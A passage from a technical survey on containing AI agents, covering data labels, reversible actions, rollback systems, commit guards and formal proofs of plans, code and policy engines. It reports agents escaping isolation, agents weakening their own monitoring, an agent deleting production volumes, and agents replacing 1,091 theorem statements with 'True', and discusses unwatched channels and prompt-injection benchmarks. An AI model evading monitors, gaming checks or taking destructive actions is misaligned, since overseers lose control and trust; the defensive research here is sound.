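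Connecting every agent to every other matched the ideal, but the number of links to monitor grows from 10 for five agents to 190 for twenty. Assigning the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. None of these measures could completely stop labels from spreading, because an agent that needs a sensitive result must also receive that result's label.

The simulation gives a rough estimate of real losses, because it counts some calls that a policy would allow. SPA's rejected plans are more direct evidence that strict labels can stop useful work, even with one agent and short tasks.

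A label system therefore needs exceptions, and one of the safer kinds limits how much information an attacker can pass through it. Garby and colleagues give the example of an isolated model that reads an untrusted email and sorts it into one of n fixed categories. If the program endorses only the category, the attacker controls at most log₂ n bits, or 3 bits for eight categories. The attacker could still cause a volume to be deleted if one category is "volume no longer needed" and the agent acts on it.

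### What gets past both kinds of limit

Labels track where data came from, but an agent can make an honest mistake using only trusted data. Rule D lets an agent that has read only its owner's files and instructions write freely, so labels alone would probably have allowed a deletion like the one at PocketOS. The policy in the Flowsh tests likewise let an agent with only trusted inputs send confidential data anywhere. Kim and colleagues point out that an owner can tighten this policy, but that doing so leads to more approval requests.

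Trusted inputs can also be wrong. An administrator may type 18 instead of 17. In the Terminal-Bench runs, Flowsh treated package repositories as trusted, which is convenient because developers install packages often. But if an attacker had planted malicious code in one of those repositories, it would have arrived with a trusted label. Girrens and Wang include the labels and tool policies in SPA's trusted computing base because a mistake in them can let an unsafe plan through.

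Any channel that the monitor doesn't watch breaks the chain of labels. Flowsh closes such channels where it can, for example by ending every background process when a command finishes. This caused 21 of its Terminal-Bench runs to fail because the task needed a process to keep running. Flowsh can't control programs outside the sandbox. If an agent writes an untrusted script to the working folder, which the policy allows, and the developer's own scheduling program runs that folder's scripts every night, the script will run even though it is correctly labeled, because the scheduler doesn't check labels.

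Agents have broken out of isolation in practice, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed two cases in which its agents weakened the company's monitoring of them.

An owner should also check whether the agent can reach the protections themselves, including the monitor's settings, the stored labels, the rules about which sources count as trusted, and the account that can approve exceptions. If the agent can change any of these, the owner should calculate the worst loss as though the monitor were switched off.

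## Making changes reversible

The worst loss an agent can cause doesn't include anything the company is certain it can restore. Having a backup somewhere isn't enough to be certain, as Crane found during the PocketOS outage.

### What counts as undoing

*Can You Undo It?* sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full. The agent or operator who is acting must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Railway's off-site copy met the first condition but not the second, because Crane could not restore it himself. The third condition failed once the rental businesses' customers arrived to collect their cars.

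If the company can't restore the exact earlier state, it may still be able to compensate at a known, limited cost, for instance with a refund. The customer gets the money back, but may have missed a rent payment in the meantime. If the agent emails the customer list to a stranger, the company can neither undo the disclosure nor compensate for it.

The study turns these distinctions into five classes, each with a suggested policy:

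| Class | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Reading a record | Act |
| R1, restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the owner |
| R2, compensable | Making a booking that has a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or spend from a budget approved earlier |
| R3, hard to recover | Changing access rights | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Publishing confidential data | Never act alone |

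*Revisable by Design* argues that a better model can't remove the difficulty of undoing an action, since no planner can unsend an email. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. A better model can still take fewer wrong actions, but the paper is right to recommend building tools with ways to compensate for their actions and leaving irreversible steps until last.

### Five mechanisms

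Delayed deletion hides data at once and erases it later. It is simple and adds little overhead, and Railway extended it to deletions made through its API after the PocketOS incident. But it does not protect against an agent that overwrites every row of a table without deleting anything.

Snapshots can also undo overwriting. The company has to keep them where the agent's credentials can't delete them, and restoring one discards every change made since it was taken.

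Staging holds the agent's changes in a separate layer until the company releases them together, so there is nothing to undo before the release. Flowsh does this with files. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that staging is hard on a live system. An agent debugging a running cluster of servers has to apply a change to see its effect, and nobody can make a private copy of the cluster for the agent.

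A database transaction groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. To keep other users from interfering, the database either locks the data or checks for conflicts at the end and restarts the transaction if it finds one. Ordinary transactions take milliseconds, but an agent may take minutes between steps. Its locks would block other users who need the same data for minutes, and a restart would throw away minutes of work. A transaction also can't undo a sent email or a request to another company's API.

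Sagas are an older answer to long jobs. Each step takes effect immediately but has a compensating step, and if something fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. Suppose a job has steps T₁, T₂ and T₃, and T₃ fails without changing anything. The full sequence is then

T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁

where C₁ and C₂ compensate for T₁ and T₂. This is a weaker promise than a transaction makes, because other people can see and use the results of T₁ before C₁ runs. A compensating step can also fail.

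### Rule E with a 48-hour delay

Suppose the company's storage service keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. Rule E also mentions 48 hours, but it limits how long a restoration may take, while the delay limits how late one can begin. Here is how a deletion might go:

| Hour | Event | What cancelling the deletion would do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent deletes volume 17, and the service hides it | Bring everything back |
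| 3 | A colleague builds a replacement from last night's backup, and customers start adding invoices to it | Bring back the old volume without the new invoices |
| 20 | An administrator notices the deletion | The same, with more invoices missing |
| 48 | The service erases the old volume | Nothing, because it is too late |

The company could also satisfy rule E after hour 48 by having the service erase a volume only after a person has confirmed the agent's work. The agent's credentials must also not let it shorten the delay or erase the hidden volume early.

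If the administrator cancels the deletion at hour 20 and switches the software back to the old volume, the data is exactly as it was before the agent acted. That satisfies rule E, but the customers' new invoices have disappeared from the software. The company therefore needs a second rule requiring that undoing the agent's change preserves what other people have done since.

*Can You Undo It?* tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. Restoring the whole saved file always erased any later edit by a colleague. Restoring the file only if nobody had changed it since protected the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake in place. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed the mistake and kept the colleague's edit when they were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the file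 unchanged for a person to resolve. The company could similarly copy new invoices onto the old volume and ask a person about any invoice that had changed on both.

Other tests in the study show that an undo can appear to succeed while losing data or reversing the wrong change. In one, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row. Undoing the creation returned the database to its original state but deleted that person's row. In a Git test, a colleague made a commit after the agent's, and undoing "the last commit" removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. These were small tests on artificial data, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

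### Labels for 536 tools

The same study labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. It put 333 of them in R0 and 115 in R4. The protocol lets developers mark their tools as, for instance, read-only or destructive. When the study converted these marks into classes, they differed from its own labels for 118 of the 481 tools it could compare. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether the agent would have to ask before acting. The developers' marks can't express compensation, so every compensable tool was among the 118.

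It isn't clear which labels are right. The study's own labels are drafts written with AI assistance, and the only human reviewer was one of its two authors. The reviewer rated 148 tools, 139 of them by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Even so, only 75 ratings matched the drafts, and 67 of the others put the tool in a less reversible class. An owner could use the list to decide what to ask about a tool, but the labels aren't reliable enough to justify letting an agent act alone.

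The study also replayed 2,158 recorded runs from AgentDojo and τ²-bench, all with the older model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when a guard based on the classes would have asked for approval. In 29 runs with successful attacks, the study could identify the action responsible. The guard would have asked in all 29, and a simple rule of asking before every write would have asked in 18. The guard would have asked in the other 11 because it treats web visits as possible leaks once the agent has read data. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have asked 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times, so knowing which writes are reversible did not reduce the number of prompts for reviewers in this replay.

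### CoAgent

Few agent systems offer rollback. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep memory and other state between tasks in *Always-On Agents*. Only 27 described a way to roll back decisions that the stored state had affected, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. They call their counts estimates, not a census, but the real share may be even lower because they searched specifically for work on rollback.

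CoAgent is one of the more thorough attempts. It lets several agents work on the same system at once, using tools that have three parts:

1. *Prepare* saves whatever a later undo will need. Before deleting a database, it copies the structure and all the rows.
2. *Execute* makes the change.
3. *Reverse* restores the earlier state from what *prepare* saved.

The order matters because, after the deletion, nothing is left from which to work out an undo.

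Some tools, such as those that send email or make payments, can't have a *reverse* part. CoAgent ranks the agents when they start. It holds back an irreversible call until every agent ranked ahead of the caller has finished, so that none of them can make a change that invalidates the call. If reversible changes happen in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes them and reapplies them in the right order.

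In one test, an agent was repairing services that ran a faulty software version while a second agent was setting up a trial release by copying the version that one of those services used. Without coordination, the second agent copied the faulty version just before the first fixed it, and both reported success. With CoAgent, the second agent received a notice that the version had changed and corrected that one setting.

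Lyu and colleagues ran ten such pairs of tasks ten times each. Agents without coordination reached a correct result in 13% of trials. CoAgent was about five percentage points less accurate than running the agents one after the other, but 1.4 times as fast. Compared with that same baseline, locking was almost no faster and restarting after conflicts was slower.

Lyu and colleagues also sketch a proof that the outcome matches what the agents would have produced by taking turns. But the proof assumes that when an agent receives a notice, it correctly works out what to change. In five of the 100 trials the agent misjudged whether the notice mattered, so the guarantee depends partly on the model.

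CoAgent deletes the saved data when an agent's session finishes, so *reverse* can't undo a mistaken deletion that someone discovers the next morning. Holding back a payment prevents earlier agents' work from making it out of date, but doesn't stop a payment to the wrong person.

Reversible tools needn't make agents less useful, though. On a cluster that originally offered only a command line, a separate agent built 25 tools. Twelve of them made changes, and the agent found a working *reverse* for each. An agent using these tools completed 63 of 71 tasks, compared with 45 for one using the command line. Lyu and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to the tools suggesting what to check.

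### STRATUS

A repair agent has a harder problem, because it starts with a broken system and may make it worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a group of agents that repair cloud systems without human help. Two agents detect and diagnose faults and have read-only access. A third makes repairs, and a fourth, the undo agent, reverses repairs that fail. The undo agent works backwards through a list of recorded changes and makes no judgements of its own.

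STRATUS scores how bad a state s is with

μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service commitments, L the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights w are positive. A crash of the whole system counts as infinitely bad. Each repair then goes as follows:

1. STRATUS records the current state.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands.
3. If μ is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the result.
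4. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

For example, stopping, patching and restarting a service might raise μ from 15 to 22 and then lower it to 11, in which case STRATUS would keep the repair. If the patch were faulty, μ might rise from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent would return it to 15. Because STRATUS undoes any repair that ends with a higher μ than it started with, no repair can leave μ higher than it was before.

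The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that undoing is exact. To help keep undoing exact, STRATUS refuses destructive commands or replaces them. For example, when the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to a backup volume instead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for data inside applications and for effects on outside systems, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

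The promise also depends on what μ measures. A repair that clears an alert but silently corrupts customers' records lowers μ, so STRATUS would keep it. The proof covers only the states before and after a failed repair, but customers also experience the state in between, where μ is 30.

With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems (69%) in the benchmark AIOpsLab, compared with 46% for the next best agent. It solved only two when limited to one attempt per problem, and three when it could retry without first undoing the failed attempt. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but this is good evidence that undoing failed attempts helped the agent make repairs as well as limiting the damage, apparently because a failed repair leaves the system harder to fix.

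STRATUS also solved 9 of 18 problems (50%) in a second benchmark, ITBench, where the previous agent solved 9%. That result is much weaker evidence, because in eight problems STRATUS restarted the failing components. The artificial faults didn't come back after a restart, whereas a real configuration error or hardware defect often would.

### Planning the undo in advance

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to plans that several agents carry out together. A language model writes the compensating steps during planning, and the software runs them in reverse order if something fails. This is flexible, but a compensating step may not get a real test until the company needs it.

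Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, look for the undo before allowing the action. A person first lists which tools reverse or compensate for which others, and gives each pairing a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores up to 1, compensation loses something for its cost, and an irreversible action scores 0. When an agent proposes a call, POLAR searches the list for a way back and scores it by its weakest step:

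φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in the way back π

It blocks any call that scores below 0.80. If a cancellation fee takes 0.3 off the score, a booking scores at most 0.7, so the agent can't make it.

On τ²-bench, POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of six models did better on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. But one of the two strongest models did worse in all three domains, presumably because customers wanted many of the irreversible actions it proposed. The scores measure completed tasks, not harm prevented, and POLAR never tests whether actions can actually be reversed.

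*L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026) describes a system developed at Amazon for running agents. The system uses reversibility to decide when an action needs review. Before an agent changes a file, L3M saves the old contents in Git. Eisenach and colleagues proved that L3M can restore those contents exactly, assuming that Git returns the data it stored. An agent may therefore make such edits without review.

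An L3M agent may also take some irreversible actions without review if a person has limited their reach in advance, for instance by listing the websites it may contact. This is a reasonable way to save reviewers' attention, but it means that not everything the agent does alone is reversible. The saved contents also last only until Git's routine clean-up removes them.

### Acting on out-of-date information

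An undo is itself a change, and the data may have moved on since the agent acted. Suppose the agent mistakenly raised a customer's discount from 5% to 50%, and a colleague then set it to 10%. A safe undo checks first:

```
UPDATE customers SET discount = 5
WHERE id = 42 AND discount = 50;
```

The discount is no longer 50%, so this command changes nothing and the colleague's correction survives.

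Every write has the same problem if the data has changed since the agent last read it. A condition inside the command, like this one or the one that guarded volume 17, is called a commit guard. Zheng and colleagues compared three kinds in a PostgreSQL database. The first blocks the write if anything in the system has changed, the second if the affected record has changed, and the third only if a condition that matters for safety no longer holds.

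None of the three guards allowed an unsafe write under the conditions the team had declared, but they blocked very different amounts of safe work. When the intervening change was harmless, such as a new audit note, the first guard blocked every write, the second blocked 80% and the third blocked none. The third is clearly best if the company can list everything that matters. The second is a useful fallback because it sometimes catches dangers nobody listed. It stopped three of the five hazards that got past the third guard.

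The second guard requires the version number of the record the agent saw. When Zheng and colleagues took this number from the model's own request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because models sometimes gave a wrong number that happened to match the new version. When the software recorded the number itself, no decisions led to unsafe writes.

Running a check as a separate step just before the write was no better than running no check when the team forced a change between the two steps. When changes came at random times, the check let through at most 0.2% of attempts. An owner who wants a guarantee can remove the gap between the steps by putting the check inside the command.

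Some conditions involve more than one record. In one test, an agent deleted a file while another program was adding a reference to it. The deletion command included a search for references, but this safeguard failed in all 100 trials in which the two operations overlapped, because the new reference wasn't yet visible to the search. The team fixed this by making both programs lock the file's record before checking it. This added about 0.2 milliseconds, but it works only if every program that adds references also locks the record first.

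Blocked agents were less likely to retry an unsafe write when the software reported which condition had failed and the current value. They retried in 1.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% when the software reported only that the version had changed and provided a possibly outdated copy of the data.

Sometimes an agent doesn't know whether its action took effect. If the connection drops just after a payment goes through, the agent may see an error and pay again. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models on 12 workflows, each with and without a lost confirmation. The agents completed 83.5% of runs when nothing went wrong, but recovered correctly in only 46.7% of the matching runs with a lost confirmation. Simply retrying duplicated an action in 53.3% of trials.

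The standard remedy is to attach a unique key to each request, so that the service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. In the three workflows whose services supported such keys, agents that used them recovered every time without duplicates. Most of the other services ignored the keys and carried out the action twice. Keeping a record on the agent's side barely helped, because the record couldn't show whether the service had acted. Before letting an agent make payments or create resources, an owner should check that the service accepts these keys or offers a reliable way to look up what has already happened.

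## Proving plans, programs and enforcement software correct

Undoing an action repairs damage only if someone notices it in time. A proof can rule out the damage beforehand in every case its assumptions cover, including cases nobody thought to test. The accounting company could ask for a proof about the plan an agent is going to follow, a program the agent has written, or the software that enforces the rules. A program called a proof checker can verify each step of the proof, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. But the checker can't check whether the proved statement is the one the company needed.

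### Proving a plan with Soteria

A monitor that checks one call at a time can let an agent walk into a dead end, where the rules forbid every remaining way to finish the task. When Dantas and colleagues searched in May 2026, they found no system that gave formally grounded guarantees for a whole task. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, try to provide them by having the agent write a plan and verifying it before the agent calls any tool:

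1. A language model turns the written policy into formal rules, and each tool's description into a contract, which consists of a precondition and a postcondition. People check the results against the policy clause by clause.
2. The model writes short plans for standard procedures, such as cancelling a booking, and Soteria verifies them for reuse.
3. For each request, the model combines these procedures into a full plan, written in a small language with tool calls and conditions.
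4. Dafny, an existing program verifier, checks that every call meets its tool's precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules. If a check fails, the model sees the error and tries again, up to eight times.
5. The agent works through the plan while a monitor checks each call.

Suppose a plan looks up a reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if that was within 24 hours. The airline also forbids cancelling once the customer has flown part of the trip. Like rule B, this rule requires an earlier step. Before every cancellation, the agent must have checked the same reservation and found that no flight had departed. Dafny keeps a list of the calls made along each path. The list for the path that ends in a cancellation contains no such check, so Soteria rejects the plan.

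Because a plan is finite, Soteria can also check that a required action happens later in the plan, a kind of requirement that no gate can enforce. One benchmark requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and Dafny can confirm that every path that writes a file later reads it. The agent can still depart from the plan and skip the required step, which Soteria detects only when the agent tries to finish.

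These are the results with Claude Opus 4.6:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Completed, no guardrail | Completed without a violation, no guardrail | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline | 50 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| τ²-bench retail | 114 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon (files and documents) | 43 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

No run with Soteria broke a rule, with this model or the three others. As with Agent-C, this follows from the design, because the monitor blocks any call that would break the rules used for scoring. He and colleagues also corrected and added rules while auditing the results, so the final rules probably fit these tasks better than a company's first set of rules would fit its own tasks. On Toolathlon, the unguarded agent finished 13 tasks, eight of them with a violation, and the agent with Soteria finished eight. Whether Soteria did better depends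 on how much those violations matter.

The proofs contributed less than Soteria's ready-made procedures or its monitor. He and colleagues switched on the parts of Soteria one by one for two smaller models on the airline tasks. Verifying the plans raised the share of tasks completed without a violation from 44% to 46% for one model and left it at 32% for the other. The ready-made procedures added 4 and 6 percentage points, and the monitor added 10 and 24. Without the monitor, agents with verified plans and ready-made procedures kept to the rules in only 80% and 58% of tasks, because they were free to depart from their plans and some plans had passed only part of the verification. Soteria has a stricter mode that permits only the steps in the plan, but then an agent can't look up a second reservation if a customer asks about it halfway through.

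Everything Dafny proves depends on the tools' contracts being accurate. The accounting company might write that delete_volume removes the named volume and leaves its backups alone. By Crane's account, Railway's command removed the backups too. Under the false contract, Dafny could verify a plan to delete a volume and restore it from a backup if someone still needed it. Soteria compares each tool's result with its contract and stops when they disagree, but only after the tool has acted.

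### Proof-carrying code

Requiring a proof from an untrusted author is an older idea from operating systems. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes proof-carrying code, a way to let ordinary programs install code in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one bad write can corrupt the whole machine. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and the code's author supplies the code with a proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel works out from the code what needs proving, checks the proof, and runs the code only if the proof is valid.

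In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a tag at address a and some data at address a + 8. Installed code may read both, but may change the data only if the tag isn't zero. The kernel promises

read(a) ∧ read(a + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 → write(a + 8))

where read and write mean that the access is safe. Suppose the installed code reads the tag, stops if it is zero, and otherwise changes the data. For this to be safe, the code needs

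read(a) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 → write(a + 8))

which follows directly from the promise. If the author leaves out the test of the tag, the code needs write(a + 8) in every case. That doesn't follow, so no valid proof exists and the kernel refuses the code. Tampering gains an attacker nothing, because the kernel either rejects the altered version or can safely run it.

Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the code then ran at full speed with no further checks. Finding a proof took about 5 to 10 seconds and sometimes required help from a programmer. This suits AI agents because the untrusted author has to find the proof, while the owner has to trust only the policy and the checker.

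The checker must be correct, however small it is. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its kernel after an automatic safety analysis, but the analysis rejects some safe programs. For example, a program might write u bytes into an 800-byte buffer and then write at most 800 − u bytes after them. The analysis tracks only that each number is between 0 and 800, so it rejects the program because the second write could end at byte 1,600. A research system called BCF lets the user supply a proof that u + (800 − u) = 800.

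Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (*Keel*, 2026) found 13 bugs in BCF's checker, which has about 5,000 lines of C. Some steps accepted whatever conclusion the user supplied, and they showed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs into the kernel. Their replacement, Keel, has a Lean proof that it accepts only valid arguments, makes no memory errors, and finishes in time proportional to its input size. It is also 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker. Anyone running Keel still has to trust the C compiler, the kernel code that works out what needs proving, and some other parts.

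### A migration that keeps every row

The accounting company could treat its agent as the untrusted author. Suppose the agent has to move customer records from a table called old to an empty table called new. The company states a precondition P and a postcondition Q, and asks for a proof of

{P} program {Q}

which means that if P holds at the start, Q holds when the program finishes. Here P requires that every row in old has a unique key, that new is empty, and that nobody else writes to either table. Q requires that new contains exactly the rows in old. The agent writes this program:

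```
for each key k in old:
    new[k] = old[k]
```

To prove something about a loop, one usually looks for an invariant, a statement that stays true however many times the loop has run. Let D be the set of keys copied so far. The invariant is that new contains exactly the keys in D, and that new[k] = old[k] for each of them. The proof then has four steps:

1. Before the loop starts, D and new are both empty, so the invariant holds.
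2. If the invariant holds for D and the program copies row k, it holds for D together with k. The copy can't overwrite an earlier row, because the keys are unique.
3. When the loop ends, D contains every key in old, so new contains every row exactly once and nothing else.
4. Each pass leaves one fewer key to copy, so the loop does end.

A version that skipped every tenth row would fail at step 2, because k would join D without its row appearing in new. A verifier would reject that program without running it, however large the table is. It would also reject the original program if P allowed duplicate keys.

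The proof assumes that the database stores exactly what the program sends. If the new table cuts names off after 50 characters and the proof's description of the database omits this, the company could lose the ends of some customers' names even though the proof is valid. The company also has to enforce the precondition, for instance by locking both tables during the migration.

### A proof for each tool call

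In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) require a proof for every tool call instead of one for a whole program. The agent runs inside software called the Airlock, which controls its only connection to the outside. In their example, a travel agency's agent may commit at most €2,000, send the customer's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. Before each call, the Airlock works out what the agent must prove to show that these conditions will hold throughout the call, whatever the tool replies. The agent writes the proof in Lean, and the Airlock makes the call if it accepts the proof and returns an error if it doesn't.

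An ordinary policy engine has to work out each decision itself, so its rules must be simple enough to evaluate as each request arrives. The Airlock only checks a proof supplied by the agent, so a condition can be any precise statement. The accounting company could require that every deleted volume has a finished snapshot that the agent can't delete, which covers most of rule E. The agent would have to prove that each deletion meets this requirement even if the storage service returns an error.

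Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold for any agent, even a hostile one, provided that the proof checker and the Airlock work correctly and the tool descriptions are accurate. Some conditions need judgement, such as whether a hotel suits a family. For these, both parties agree in advance on a model and a prompt, and they treat the model's verdict as true. The proof covers how the agent uses the verdict but not whether the verdict is right. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a related scheme, in which a short cryptographic certificate can show that an action obeys the policy without revealing all the private data behind it.

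### What VeriGuard proves

"Formally verified" can refer to a fairly small part of an agent's software. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a written safety request into a short Python function that allows or blocks actions. The model also writes a precondition and a postcondition for the function. VeriGuard asks the user about ambiguities, or resolves them itself if no user is available. It then runs automatically generated tests and uses the program verifier Nagini to prove that the function meets its conditions.

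The proof covers this function but not the programs the agent writes. While the agent works, another model reads the agent's text and fills in the function's arguments. If that model labels volume 17 as staging when it is in production, the verified function approves the deletion, as it should for a staging volume, and the company loses its production data. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a user has to check the generated conditions because they can be wrong.

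With VeriGuard, no attack in the Agent Security Bench tests succeeded against any of four models. The formal proof contributed little to this result, because when the team added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before the proof step. Asking a language model whether each action broke the policy also stopped every attack, although agents then finished fewer tasks in most of the tests. On a separate test of rules for web tasks, the verified functions and the model supplying their arguments still gave the wrong answer in about 3% to 5% of cases, mostly by blocking permitted actions.

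### Type checking as proof

For some properties, programmers may hardly notice the proof. Many programming languages give every value a type, such as number or text, and reject a program that uses a value of the wrong type. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) describes type checking as a special case of proof-carrying code, in which the type annotations are the proof and the type checker is the proof checker.

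*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies type checking to agents that act by writing programs in Haskell, a language whose types also show what effects a program can have, such as writing to a file. In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography and may include only entries from DBLP, a computer science database. The function that adds an entry to the file accepts only values of type "Trusted Bib", and the only way to obtain such a value is to fetch it from DBLP. The agent can use any code to sort and filter entries, but a program that adds an invented entry fails the type check and never runs.

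The accounting company could enforce rule B in the same way. Its delete function would accept only a "Snapshotted Volume", and the only function that produces one would take a snapshot and wait for it to finish. Like the formula for rule B, this would not protect invoices that customers add after the snapshot, because the agent could keep the value and use it later.

Some policies also need checks while the program runs. Zhou and colleagues used an existing Haskell library to test a policy that tracks labels on office chat tasks from AgentDojo. To simulate the worst case, whenever part of the agent read a planted instruction, they replaced that part's whole prompt with the attacker's text. With the policy on, all 735 attacks failed for each of four models. Without it, between 114 and 310 succeeded per model. The policy also reduced the share of tasks completed from 67–76% to 40–48%. Security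 this strict is probably worth the lost tasks for an agent that reads strangers' messages and can also delete volumes, but not for one that only drafts replies.

The guarantee holds only if the software around the agent follows the same type rules as the agent's programs, and the functions behind the types do what their names suggest. If the snapshot function returns before the snapshot has finished, every program that uses it still passes the type check.

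### Everything that rule A depends on

None of these proofs covers the whole chain of software between the agent and the data. For the company to guarantee that the agent never deletes a production volume, all of the following have to be right at once:

| Part | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Policy | The rule covers every command that can delete a volume, and the labels identify every production volume |
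| Policy engine | It refuses every request that the policy forbids |
| Gateway | It submits every request to the engine and forwards exactly the request that the engine approved |
| Credential store | It holds the only keys that can delete production volumes, and never reveals them to the agent |
| Sandbox | The agent can reach the storage service only through the gateway |
| Operating system | The agent can't read or alter the memory and files of the other parts |

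A perfect policy engine on the developer's machine would not have helped PocketOS if the agent could use the token it found without going through the engine.

The policy engine is the part with the most published proofs. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes seven properties proved in Lean, including that "forbid" always overrides "permit", that Cedar refuses by default, and that the order of the rules makes no difference. The proofs cover a model of Cedar with about 1,700 lines, while customers run a separate program with nearly 16,000 lines of Rust. To check that the two agree, the team runs millions of random policies and requests through both every day and compares the results. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing exposed 21 more, including one in a package for reading internet addresses. According to slides from luxas.dev, these methods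 all missed nine others.

These properties are easy to misread. Suppose the company writes rule A like this, with "environment" misspelled:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"delete_volume", resource)
when { resource.enviroment == "production" };
```

No volume has an attribute with that name, so evaluating the rule causes an error, and Cedar ignores rules that cause errors. If another rule lets the agent manage volumes, the deletion goes ahead. This doesn't contradict the theorem that "forbid" beats "permit", because the "forbid" rule never applied. Cedar's validator would catch the misspelling if the company had given it a list of volumes' attributes. One of the seven theorems is that a rule that passes the validator can't cause a type error like this one, but the theorem helps only companies that run the validator.

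AWS went further with AuthV2, a different authorization engine, and proved that the production code itself matches its specification. According to *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, this took four years, and the new engine is three times as fast as the one it replaced. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a less laborious way to extend verification to the running code, by automatically generating C from a much narrower rule language. It also notes that this kind of verification changes what must be trusted but doesn't remove the need for trust.

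The best-known operating-system proof concerns seL4, a microkernel, or very small core that manages memory and passes messages between programs. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4's 8,700 lines of C behave only as a mathematical specification allows. The work took about 20 person-years. The proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later proofs extended the result to compiled code on some processors and showed that a correctly configured seL4 stops programs from altering or reading each other's data, though timing can still leak information.

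Agents mostly run on Linux, which is far larger and has no such proof. The company could run the agent's copy of Linux as a guest on top of seL4 and keep the gateway and the credentials in separate compartments. An agent that took over its whole copy of Linux still could not read the credentials. But if the gateway approved the wrong deletion, seL4 would still deliver its messages correctly.

### Proofs written by AI

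Few companies could spend 20 person-years protecting a database, but with AI, proofs are starting to take much less work. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts, one of which proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that this proof has a version in Lean and that many of the other manuscripts also include proofs that a program can check.

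The nearest equivalent for systems software is the compiler CompCert, which translates C programs into processor instructions and comes with a proof that the translation preserves the program's behaviour. The original seL4 proof had to assume, among other things, that its compiler did this. The first verified version of CompCert took about three person-years. Wang and colleagues moved a much larger recent version from the proof assistant Rocq to Lean in about six weeks, with one expert directing AI agents. Of the expert's 1,071 interactions with the agents, only three gave technical direction. The two times aren't directly comparable, because moving a proof is easier than inventing one when the definitions and the structure of the argument already exist.

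The most useful finding for owners of agents is probably that the agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with the word "True", which Wang and colleagues discovered when they first audited the translation. Lean accepts a proof of "True" immediately because there is nothing to prove, and the project had built without any warning. The team caught the problem by having independent agents compare each statement with the original before the main proof work began. They ran 11 rounds of these reviews.

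Wang and colleagues then let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra try to improve the compiler for 24 hours of working time. Programs compiled with its version took 11.7% less time to run on average than those compiled with the original CompCert, and the main correctness theorem still held. This is proof-carrying code on a large scale. The agent could rewrite a critical program freely because Lean would reject any version whose proof failed. The accounting company could let an agent maintain its gateway in the same way if it had a useful theorem that every new version had to satisfy.

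Finding that theorem is harder for a production system than for mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

Rule A is about as short: □¬(delete(v) ∧ production(v)). But mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what addition and powers are, whereas the meaning of "delete" depends on the storage service's code, and the meaning of "production" depends on labels that the company's staff maintain. Within weeks of the PocketOS incident, Railway changed how its API deletes volumes. A proof about the old behaviour would still have been valid, but it would no longer have applied to the software in use.

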